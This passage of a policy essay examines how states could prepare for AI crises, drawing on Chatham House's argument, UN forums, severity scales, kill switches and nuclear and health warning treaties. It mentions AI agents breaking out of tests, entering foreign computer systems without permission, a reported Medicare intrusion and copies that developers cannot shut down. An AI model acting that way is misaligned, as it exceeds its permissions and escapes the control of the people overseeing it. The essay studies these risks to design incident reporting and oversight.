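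Governments mostly came to discuss development and capacity-building rather than emergencies. In the written submissions beforehand, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The first two of the four areas of emerging agreement in the co-chairs' summary were AI's promise for development, provided that states weigh its risks, and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. EJIL: Talk! found that participants said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. Governments made those statements before the Hugging Face breach became public, so their priorities may have changed since.

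The UN also launched an AI for Good Global Commission that week to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. Its members include heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

By late 2026, neither the panel nor the Dialogue had a role in managing crises. The Dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027, so a government that found an AI agent in its hospitals in August 2026 would have had to wait nine months to raise it there.

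## Whether AI governance should be organised around crises

Because of gaps like the UN's lack of a crisis role, many people say AI governance should focus on crises. They may be making a political claim, that states won't agree on much until a crisis makes inaction too damaging, so they should have plans ready for that moment. Or they may be making an institutional claim, that an international AI body should mainly respond to crises.

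Either claim can hold without the other. A government that accepts the political claim might keep a draft treaty ready for a disaster, yet that treaty might only set up yearly inspections of data centres. Banking reform after the 2008 crisis similarly produced rules that supervisors apply in ordinary years. Conversely, ten governments could open an overnight desk for AI incidents next year, without any disaster prompting them, because each wants a warning. They would be acting on the institutional claim, and their agreement would be a small counterexample to the political one.

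The claims also need different evidence. The political claim can be checked against the history of when states reach agreements, and the institutional claim against how emergency teams perform and what they do between emergencies.

### Chatham House's case for preparing

Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, published a detailed defence of the political claim in March 2026. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue as follows:

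1. The states and companies that matter most have reasons to refuse binding limits. The United States can regulate its companies at home and prefers to shield them. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Many other countries care more about getting the technology than about restricting it.
2. Better summits and clearer principles do not change these reasons.
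3. A severe and visible event can change them. It raises the cost of doing nothing, shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would block action.
4. The opening is brief, because attention moves on and old interests return.
5. States should therefore prepare agreements, institutions and technical tools before the event.

They accept that limited cooperation is possible without a crisis, and they call their approach second best to agreement in advance. They do not claim that crises are desirable or reliably produce good governance. They decline to say what good governance would contain, since its advocates range from people who fear human extinction to people who want AI to advance faster.

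Their evidence comes mainly from three crises, which they studied through published sources and interviews with experts.

In 2007–08 the collapse of the American market for risky mortgages froze credit around the world. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to lend to banks, guarantee them and bail them out. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum and agreed on Basel III, a set of capital standards for banks. Regulators now score the world's most important banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision.

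In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service, and some trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. A researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name that the program looked up. Britain later centralised its response to cyber crises, but states created few international arrangements for responding to them.

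COVID-19 led to even less cooperation relative to its scale. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments chose policies as different as Sweden's voluntary measures and China's compulsory quarantines. The official death toll passed 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The later Pandemic Agreement has either no guidance or only non-binding guidance on fair access to vaccines and on paying for preparedness.

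Wilkinson and colleagues explain the different outcomes with four factors: how people frame the event, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. The table applies these factors to each case.

| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | A shared threat with well-understood causes | A technical fault with a simple repair | Disputed origins, politicised expertise |
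| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries | In Britain, a new cyber security centre | A WHO without power to enforce |
| Existing channels | Financial authorities and the G20 | Informal contacts between companies and officials | Emergency procedures in a weakened WHO |
| Incentives | All major economies suffered at once | Random harm in many countries | Competition for vaccines, mutual blame |
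| Lasting international result | Financial Stability Board, Basel III | Clearer norms for states' conduct online | Little |

Their recommendations follow from these factors. States should draft agreements in modules that they can combine to fit the event, and agree on "red lines", levels of risk that none of them will accept. Governments should give their AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis, and the institutes' international network should host rapid-response teams. Companies should open emergency channels to governments, since they hold most of the information. Diplomats need direct lines to their counterparts, and investigators need ways to establish jointly what caused an event, so that people do not rely on rumours. Poorer countries need help to prepare, partly because states that were absent when the financial rules were written still had to accept them.

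Most of this supports the political claim. The crisis duties proposed for safety institutes come closer to supporting the institutional claim, but the institutes would take them on alongside their research.

### How well the cases support the conclusion

Wilkinson and colleagues consider crises that led to little cooperation, which makes their argument more credible than if they had listed only successes. Besides COVID-19, they mention climate change, where governments' commitments still fall short of the problem. These failures support the modest conclusion that a crisis alone is not enough to produce cooperation.

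The cases give much weaker support to the idea that a crisis is necessary. Testing that idea would require looking at agreements that states reached without a crisis, but all three case studies begin with one. One of the paper's own examples is evidence against it. The United States had a draft amendment on hydrofluorocarbons ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues cite this to show the value of having a draft ready, but they say political alignment finally made agreement possible, and they name no emergency that caused it.

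AI is itself a partial exception. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body of companies, officials and researchers. There had been no AI disaster on the scale of the financial crisis. However, the new organisation's purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI, which requires far less of members than a binding limit on what developers may build. The political claim is most plausible for binding limits and much less plausible for an agreement to exchange warnings.

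It is also hard to tell which of the four factors mattered, or whether three would have been enough. Only the financial crisis led to major new international rules, and it had all four in its favour. The pandemic does show that an existing channel is not enough, since the WHO had emergency procedures and used them.

It is even unclear how much of the response machinery existed before the crises. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises mostly empower existing institutions, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites the same three cases as examples of networks built during the crisis. The financial response combined old and new, because leaders adapted the finance ministers' G20. The WannaCry response also used both old contacts and a new national centre.

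An AI crisis might resemble the pandemic more than the 2008 financial crash. In 2008 every major economy had failing banks, so each gained from a common rescue. But if an American company's AI agent disabled hospitals in India, India would suffer the harm and the United States would be blamed, so the US government might have reason to dispute the facts. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves expect cooperation to be least likely when governments contest the origin of a crisis and can blame someone else.

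### Irreversible harm and slow harm

A plan that relies on a crisis to bring states together assumes that they can still repair the damage afterwards, which may not be true of the first serious AI event. A pathogen designed with the help of AI could spread around the world before ministers met, and so could copies of an AI system that nobody was able to shut down.

Supporters of the political claim can reply that they are telling governments to prepare, not to wait. They can add that a smaller event may come first, like WannaCry, which was serious enough to change British policy but limited enough for the country to recover. But governments cannot choose the size of the first event, and preparations for an irreversible one have to take effect before it happens. For risks of this kind, the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting limits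 in advance, and keeping ways for people to take over or shut down a system. Each new model needs routine testing, which a treaty held in reserve for a crisis cannot provide.

Other harms build up so gradually that no one declares an emergency. For example, if AI takes over the tasks on which junior lawyers learn their profession, a country might notice only after ten years that it has too few experienced lawyers. The World Internet Conference counts effects on employment and education among these gradual harms and recommends sustained monitoring with early adjustment. A body set up to handle crises would have little reason to look at such harms.

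One reply is that governments could agree on a threshold at which a slow trend counts as an event. The scores for important banks work this way, since a bank that passes a threshold is supervised more closely even if there has been no crash. Governments could promise to meet if the number of trainee lawyers fell by a fifth, for instance. Somebody would still have to collect the figures every year and check that countries counted trainees in the same way, so using thresholds also depends on routine administration.

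Gradual neglect can also cause a sudden crisis. In March 2017, two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the attack exploited, but many organisations, including the NHS, had not installed it everywhere. Officials could have prevented more harm by pressing hospitals to install the patch in April than any team could by responding in May.

### Emergency powers

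Responding quickly to a crisis usually means letting fewer people decide. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare powers to demand data quickly and to restrict an AI system's operation temporarily. An official with such powers could suspend a model that millions of people use. The danger is that the powers remain after the emergency ends, or that officials learn to call ordinary problems emergencies.

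Like governments, international organisations face this danger. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen studied bodies including the UN Security Council and the WHO. He distinguishes exceptional powers that become normal from those that critics contain, and argues that the outcome depends on how convincingly each side can make its case about whether the powers are proportionate.

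As safeguards, Wilkinson and colleagues propose that the powers take effect automatically when a condition that governments defined in advance is met, that courts set limits on them, and that officials be open about how they use them. Global Business Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* likewise calls for emergency powers over digital systems to be lawful, proportionate and open to review.

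A trigger written in advance makes it harder for leaders to declare an emergency for convenience, but it does not determine when the emergency ends. Wilkinson and colleagues do not include an expiry date in their list of safeguards. Governments could add one. For example, an order to suspend a model might lapse after 14 days unless a court or parliament renewed it, because the people who use a power should not decide whether to extend it.

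How serious the objection is for an international AI body depends on the body's powers. If it only passes on warnings and arranges calls, its members keep the power to suspend a model, and the body has little power to abuse. A body that could order a shutdown would need its own time limits and some form of appeal. Even without formal emergency powers, hasty decisions can last. Advanced economies dominated rule-making after the 2008 financial crisis and gave poorer countries little say, and Wilkinson and colleagues find that the resulting inequities persist.

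### Skill and contacts

A team that handles only crises may go years without one. In that time, its members could lose touch with how current models work and with the people at companies and foreign ministries they would need to call.

Table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an invented emergency, show how much a crisis response depends on arrangements made beforehand. The American research organisation RAND ran several in Europe on AI safety and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that countries negotiated too slowly during the simulated crises and that governments relied on whatever the developer chose to share. The researchers suggest that governments use public funding and purchasing to obtain more information. Such contracts take months to negotiate,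 so governments would have to start before an emergency. Officials facing a real disaster might move faster than those in the exercises, but they would also be more tired and have worse information.

Supporters of a dedicated crisis team can point out that firefighters also spend much of their time waiting, and keep up their skills by practising. But practice is less effective for maintaining contacts in other countries. An evaluator who has spent six months comparing test results with a colleague in Seoul knows whom to call there and how far to trust a hurried answer, and a yearly exercise is a poor substitute for that experience.

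The plan for rapid-response teams in the network of institutes shows a way to combine routine work with crisis response. Specialists would do their ordinary jobs until an incident called them away. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the network because its members already test models together and have agreements with leading developers. The plan's weakness is that China does not belong to the network, and Wilkinson and colleagues would start with allied countries that already trust each other. The teams would therefore have few contacts in China, where they might especially need them.

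This is a strong reason to reject the full institutional claim. An AI body can have a duty to respond to crises without making that its main work, and regular work on testing and reporting would probably make it better at responding.

### What preparation consists of

Plans for AI emergencies often cover loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. The practical preparation is much the same as for other emergencies: a list of contacts, a severity scale, agreed first steps, and exercises to test them.

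*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends that a government name a lead institution for each class of crisis, down to the office if possible, and check its standing contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps cost little. Global Business Outlook also recommends a national contact point that answers at any hour. The Medicare intrusion shows how slowly information can travel without one. News of OpenAI's email took about nine days to reach Australia's prime minister, according to *Kurš kuru kontrolē*, an article on the Latvian news site Jauns.lv. The contact list therefore has to include companies as well as governments, and someone has to call the numbers occasionally to check that they still work.

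With a severity scale, everyone knows how seriously to take a report. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that Chinese frameworks and recent European and American rules are converging on graded responses and rapid reporting. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes loss of control among its four catastrophic risks. It calls for developers to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest risk tier, so that authorities can plan before the model exists.

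States would need a common scale for events as well as for models. A simple scale for loss of control might have three levels. The examples are only illustrative.

| Level | What has happened | Agreed first step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent breaks out of a test, and its developer stops it | The developer reports the event and keeps the logs |
| 2 | An agent is active on other people's systems, but its developer can still stop it | The developer shuts it down, and governments warn the owners |
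| 3 | Copies run on computers that the developer does not control | Countries hosting the computers cut them off, and every member receives a warning |

Developers can build some of the first steps in a crisis response into the technology. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output, from kill switches, which pause or shut down the whole system. A developer's kill switch would deal with level 2 if a named person had permission to use it at any hour. It might do nothing at level 3, in which case governments would have to cut off computing power. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that this is easier in the countries where the computers are. Countries with large data centres therefore need a place in the plan even if they have no leading AI developer.

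Exercises reveal which parts of a plan fail. In April 2026 the WHO held Polaris II, a two-day simulation of an outbreak of a fictional bacterium, with 26 countries and territories, 600 health emergency experts and more than 25 partner organisations. Countries activated their emergency workforces and tested how information flowed between them, according to allAfrica's *Practicing Today for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026). NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise has brought together more than 1,300 cyber defenders, reports FDD (2026), an American think tank. FDD also describes participants in allied training who struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. A written plan can easily overlook this problem, which would matter in an AI crisis because an AI agent would keep operating overnight.

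An AI exercise needs realistic scenarios, and developers are well placed to supply them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that traces, step by step, how people can lose control of a system. It suggests that companies share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in response plans and exercises. As *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out, allies can exchange a library of scenarios more easily than intelligence, because the scenarios describe possible threats without revealing what a government knows about real ones.

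### How far countries have prepared

The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026 assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, led the programme behind it. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, as well as researchers and standards experts from Europe.

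The assessors used public information up to 31 August 2026. They covered 24 countries, including the United States, China, Brazil and Ethiopia. Thirteen were high-income, eight were upper-middle-income and three were poorer. They sorted 130 detailed indicators into 22 broader ones and graded each country on these. A grade in the top two tiers meant that a country had "relatively stable arrangements".

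| Broader indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and shared standards | 14 |
| Notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |

Twice as many countries took part in international mechanisms as had stable arrangements for cross-border warning and practice. Around 40 per cent had stable arrangements for emergency response and learning from incidents. The assessors conclude that cooperation still centres on membership and dialogue. They recommend specialist contact points across borders, agreed criteria for escalating an incident, response deadlines and joint exercises.

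The figure of seven is based on a single grade for notification, case sharing and exercises, so it does not show how many countries are good at any one of them. Public sources also miss confidential arrangements, so two intelligence services that warn each other every week might not appear in the data. The assessors chose countries partly because public information about them was available, and they warn against extending the results to other countries or reading them as a ranking.

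The figure may overstate the countries' readiness in one respect, because a warning needs both a sender and a prepared recipient. The 24 countries form 276 possible pairs. If only the seven have working arrangements, both countries have them in at most 21 of those pairs.

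## Duties to warn other countries of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Two treaties already oblige most countries to warn others of an emergency. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has more than 120 parties, and the International Health Regulations cover almost every country. Together they are the main counterexample to the theory's pairing of crisis work with closed sharing. States wrote them for emergencies, yet they are binding, rely on formal organisations and spread warnings to all members.

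### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 km away, and its staff first suspected a leak from their own plant. Readings elsewhere in Sweden and the direction of the wind soon pointed to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied that anything had happened, but that evening state television announced the accident in a few sentences. Other governments had lost more than two days in which they could have protected people, for example by giving out iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid best if taken before exposure or within a few hours of it.

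States adopted the convention five months later, on 26 September 1986. It entered into force on 27 October, 30 days after the first three states agreed to be bound, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). This speed supports the claim that a crisis can make governments accept binding rules.

The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state to give notice if an accident meets four conditions:

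1. It involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel.
2. The state runs the facility, or has jurisdiction or control over the people or companies that do.
3. Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
4. The release has crossed a border or may do so, and could matter for radiation safety in another state.

The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. The IAEA passes this notice to all parties to the convention, its own members and any other country the release may reach. The state then sends what it knows about the cause, the amount released, the weather and the protective measures it has taken, and updates these details as the emergency develops. Countries can get the details from the IAEA on request.

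Contact points in each country and at the IAEA must be available at all times, and the IAEA keeps the list of them up to date.

The convention also gives wide discretion to the state where the accident happens. That state judges whether a release could matter to other countries. It must then notify them "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. It can give follow-up details in confidence, which limits how others may use them. The list of covered facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons, so reporting accidents with them is voluntary. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and it does not authorise the IAEA to announce an accident based on its own evidence. Countries can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins.

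When an earthquake damaged the Fukushima nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, Japan informed the IAEA the same day. In April the plant's operator released slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no advance warning. Japanese officials maintained that the water posed no significant risk abroad. The two governments could disagree because the duty to warn depends on a judgement about whether the risk is significant.

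In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. French and German scientists traced it to the area of the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear complex there was the source. No country ever reported an accident, even though independent measurements had revealed the release. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm anyone, so a state could argue that it had no duty to report.

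### The International Health Regulations

The WHO's older rules on reporting diseases covered only a few, such as cholera and yellow fever. In 2002 and 2003, SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread from China to more than two dozen countries while Chinese officials concealed its extent. WHO members then adopted much broader regulations on 23 May 2005, which entered into force on 15 June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* from Bahrain's Ministry of Health.

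A report of an outbreak goes through several stages:

1. National authorities assess an urgent report within 48 hours.
2. They must always notify the WHO of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new type of human influenza, and SARS. For other events they answer four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? Two positive answers are enough to require notification.
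3. The state notifies the WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment.
4. The WHO shares what other countries need to know to protect themselves, in confidence if necessary.
5. The WHO's director-general consults a committee of outside experts and decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern".

Even if a state reports nothing, the WHO can act on news articles, doctors' reports or information from another government. It must ask the state concerned to confirm the report, and the state has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. If the state refuses to cooperate and the danger justifies it, the WHO may pass the information to other countries. States also have 24 hours to report evidence of a risk outside their own territory, for example when a traveller brings in a dangerous disease.

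The affected state can present its views before the director-general declares an emergency, but it cannot veto the declaration. In the terms of the theory of formal organisations, members have delegated to the director-general the authority to decide whether there is an emergency. This authority is limited because a declaration leads only to recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them, so members keep control over their response.

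In June 2024, after considering more than 300 proposals, members adopted amendments to the regulations. According to Bahrain's ministry, the amendments' aims include improving information sharing and creating a new category, the "pandemic emergency". The amended text published by the Council of the EU requires states to give the WHO the contact details of a national authority and a national focal point, and to confirm them every year. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025.

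The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, according to HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. The amendments entered into force in Canada only in May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the WHO. Countries can therefore be bound by different versions of even a nearly universal duty, and a leading power can leave the organisation that receives the warnings.

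### COVID-19

The early weeks of COVID-19 show how the regulations worked under pressure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO staff find a public notice from Wuhan's health authority and online reports about a cluster of pneumonia cases |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for confirmation |
| 3 January | Chinese officials provide information |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all member states |
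| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The emergency committee meets and is divided |
| 30 January | The director-general declares an international emergency |

The WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources, which the regulations allow it to use. China took about two days to answer a request that it should have answered within one. All member states still received an alert five days after the WHO first heard of the cases.

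The delays on either side of that alert were more serious. Doctors in Wuhan had seen unusual cases earlier in December, and the police reprimanded some of those who warned their colleagues. A duty to notify binds the national government, but it has little effect if people lower down are afraid to pass on bad news. After the alert, the WHO took another 25 days to declare an emergency, and by then the virus had reached 18 countries outside China. The regulations gave the director-general no option between declaring an emergency and not declaring one. The category added in 2024 ranks above the existing emergency, so it would not have helped a committee that was unsure in January.

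Many governments then did little until March. Chatham House used the pandemic as an example of weak international cooperation, which fairly describes the response. The duty to warn had more mixed results. The system spread an early alert to everyone, but it could not make China more forthcoming or make other countries act on the alert.

### Omicron and the cost of reporting

A country that promptly reports an outbreak can face travel restrictions as a result, as South Africa did in November 2021. Its scientists identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus with an unusual number of mutations, and the country reported it to the WHO on 24 November. On 26 November the WHO named the variant Omicron, and Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The European Union and the United States soon imposed similar restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the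 bans to a punishment for being good at detecting variants.

Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. The bans thus targeted the country that had looked hardest for the variant, when it was already in Europe. Under the regulations, states must not restrict travel more than protecting health requires, and they must give the WHO their reasons within 48 hours if they significantly interfere with travel. The regulations set no penalty for ignoring these rules.

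Travel and trade restrictions can discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. Suppose that a country which reports an outbreak loses C to these restrictions. If it hides the outbreak, others find out with probability p, and the country then loses C plus a further D because nobody trusts it. It loses less on average by reporting if p(C + D) is greater than C, which means that p must be above C / (C + D). If C is 100 and D is 50, the chance of discovery must be above two-thirds. If other countries halve their restrictions, which lowers C to 50, the threshold falls to one-half.

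The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the help a country may receive and the lives that early action may save. Still, it shows that independent detection and protection for the reporting country can partly replace each other. A country will report despite large losses if concealment is likely to fail, but those losses matter much more when concealment is easy, as it may be in AI.

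Another way to encourage reporting is to reward it. Negotiators at the WHO have been working on a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and receive fairer access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) described the talks as making progress in September. Rebel News reports that the talks ended on 13 November without a final text and that the new deadline is May 2027. The Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in 2025, cannot open for signature until they finish that text.

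### Five parts of a duty to warn

Both treaties have to specify what triggers the duty to warn, how fast the state must act, who receives the warning, whether others can report, and how to protect a state that reports.

| Design part | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that could matter for safety abroad | Four listed diseases, or two positive answers to four questions |
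| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after an assessment of up to 48 hours |
| Recipient | Affected states and the IAEA, which tells the rest | The WHO, which tells the rest |
| Independent reports | No such role for the IAEA in the convention | The WHO can use other sources and ask for confirmation |
| Protection of the reporting state | Details can be given in confidence | Limits on travel and trade measures, without penalties |

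*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that nuclear power, aviation and healthcare already have incident reporting, while initiatives for AI are not yet widely used. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on civil nuclear power and aviation to propose a compulsory national system for AI. An international duty to warn other countries of AI incidents would depend on national systems like this.

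#### Trigger

The definition of an AI incident determines which events a government hears about. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions. One public database includes alleged harm and near misses. Another, the AIAAIC Repository, counts only events that become public, so it would have excluded the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI disclosed it.

Legal definitions of AI incidents often require harm to have occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires actual harm for most reports of serious incidents. Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or property damage. But a developer might detect the theft and never learn what the thief did with the weights. The paper therefore proposes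 a short list of events that governments would escalate at once, modelled on the four diseases: theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, and a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Some argue that an early trigger is justified if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Theft of a powerful model's weights could meet all three conditions.

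Such a list suits AI better than the nuclear convention's test of significance, which leaves much to the reporting state's judgment. But there is no test for loss of control equivalent to the laboratory tests that confirm smallpox. When Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, they classified an autonomous agent's "strategic misalignment" as loss of control, yet the criteria produced only an alert. An AI treaty would need more concrete wording, such as a requirement to report whenever an agent enters a computer system in another country without permission. That would have covered the Medicare intrusion even though the agent did little damage.

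Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If these cases triggered an international warning, it would be in force permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest following banks, which track their fraud losses and escalate when these exceed an agreed tolerance. Governments would then report an abnormal rise in such cases. They would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic use different categories for related problems.

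#### Deadline

Nuclear operators learn of an accident before their governments do, but states have regulated nuclear plants closely for decades and own many of the operators. AI developers are mostly private companies with fewer duties to report. A deadline for reporting AI incidents therefore has to cover both the company's report to its government and that government's report to other countries.

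The nuclear convention places the duty to warn on the state with jurisdiction over the operator. An equivalent AI treaty would have made the United States responsible for reporting an intrusion by OpenAI's agent, wherever the server was.

When a reporting deadline starts to run matters as much as how long it is. The health regulations allow 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification. If the same 72 hours had applied to OpenAI from the day it discovered the intrusion, the company would have had to report by 14 August, 27 days before it sent its email. A deadline that started only when the company was sure of the facts would not have made it report any sooner.

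A short deadline will produce some false alarms, which both treaties allow for. The nuclear convention calls for the data "as then available" and for later updates, and the health regulations let a state consult the WHO when it lacks the information to complete its assessment. A company could similarly report within a day that an agent may have entered a foreign system, and withdraw the report if its logs showed otherwise.

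#### Recipient

After a nuclear accident, weather data give a good idea of which countries are at risk, but an AI agent's next target may have no connection with its last one. So a central contact point that alerts everyone matters more for AI than for radiation. Like the IAEA, it should also warn exposed countries that have not joined the treaty. A direct warning to the affected state is still useful, since its officials can secure their systems.

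A detailed AI incident report can also reveal a developer's capabilities. Nuclear accident reports carry less of this risk, because knowing the amount of iodine in a radioactive cloud is little help in building a better reactor. The nuclear convention's two stages suit this problem, since all countries could receive a short notice and those with exposed systems could then request, in confidence, the method behind the incident.

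The convention is less helpful if even a short notice would reveal sensitive information. For example, a government might not want to disclose that an unreleased model can escape a secure test environment. An AI treaty could let the government withhold the model's name and abilities if it told other countries how to protect themselves.

#### Independent reports

Sweden detected fallout without Soviet cooperation, and a hospital in Bangkok can recognise a new disease without help from the country where it began. AI incidents may leave no physical trace. The evidence is often logs that a company controls and can delete, and the Australian government missed the intrusion into its own server. An AI body therefore needs independent sources more than the IAEA or the WHO does, but fewer are available.

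An international AI body could receive reports from cloud providers, security researchers, affected organisations and employees of AI companies. Like the WHO, it could ask the developer's home government to confirm a report within 24 hours, and warn other countries if the government refused. The reprimands in Wuhan suggest that very few employees would report to the body without legal protection.

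Disputes about where an AI incident originated would also be common. Scientists can use wind records to help trace a radioactive cloud, though the ruthenium case shows that a government may still deny the result. An AI agent can route its traffic through several countries, and an attacker can run a copy of another developer's model. Accusing one state might start a long argument while the agent keeps running.

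The duty to report risks outside a state's own territory avoids this problem. A government could report what it saw on its own systems, such as the files an agent opened and the addresses it used, without saying who was responsible. Other countries could then start searching their logs immediately. Investigators would still have to find out where the agent came from eventually, because its developer may be the only one able to stop it.

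#### Protection of the reporting state

In AI, two countries may fear the consequences of reporting an incident. The developer's home country may fear that other governments will ban the company's products, and the country where the AI agent did damage may fear revealing that its own security is poor. Companies would also worry about lawsuits and lost customers. South Africa faced travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant, and such penalties discourage reporting. This problem could be worse for AI because incidents are easier to conceal than nuclear fallout.

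Governments could adapt the rule on travel restrictions to AI. A country that blocked a reported model would have to explain why within 48 hours, limit the block to the systems at risk, and review it after a fixed period. The rule should still let a government disconnect an AI agent that is attacking its hospitals. But a general ban on a company's products, based only on the company's own report, would discourage other companies from reporting.

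Gomez and colleagues also cite aviation's rule that investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. An AI treaty could similarly keep reports from being used to decide punishments, except in cases of recklessness or when a company tried to hide the incident. But the WHO's experience suggests that such promises are not enough on their own. In 2021, a rule against excessive travel restrictions did not stop countries from banning travel from South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant. A penalty for excessive bans, or a reward for reporting such as free technical help with repairs, would be more dependable for the reporting state.

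### A severity scale for AI

Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA introduced in 1990, to tell the public how serious a nuclear accident is. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated at level 7. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) names INES as a model for internationally agreed categories of AI risk, but proposes no levels or criteria.

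*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, has a more developed plan for a "common hazard scale". Several government agencies and national laboratories would define its levels within six months and test them against real incidents. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and models at higher levels would need stronger safeguards. The scale is based on the hazard categories of nuclear facilities and the safety levels of biological laboratories.

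Despite its nuclear origins, this scale rates how dangerous a model could be, while INES rates how serious a particular event was. A model at the highest level might cause only a trivial incident, and a model at a low level could do serious damage if thousands of hospitals relied on it. A foreign government therefore could not use the proposed scale to judge how worried to be about a specific report.

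Classifying models by level could still help define when a country must warn others. A treaty might require immediate notice whenever a model above a certain level escaped its developer's control, even if no one had been harmed. Other countries would first have to accept the levels, which may be difficult if American defence and intelligence agencies help set them using evidence that foreigners cannot see.

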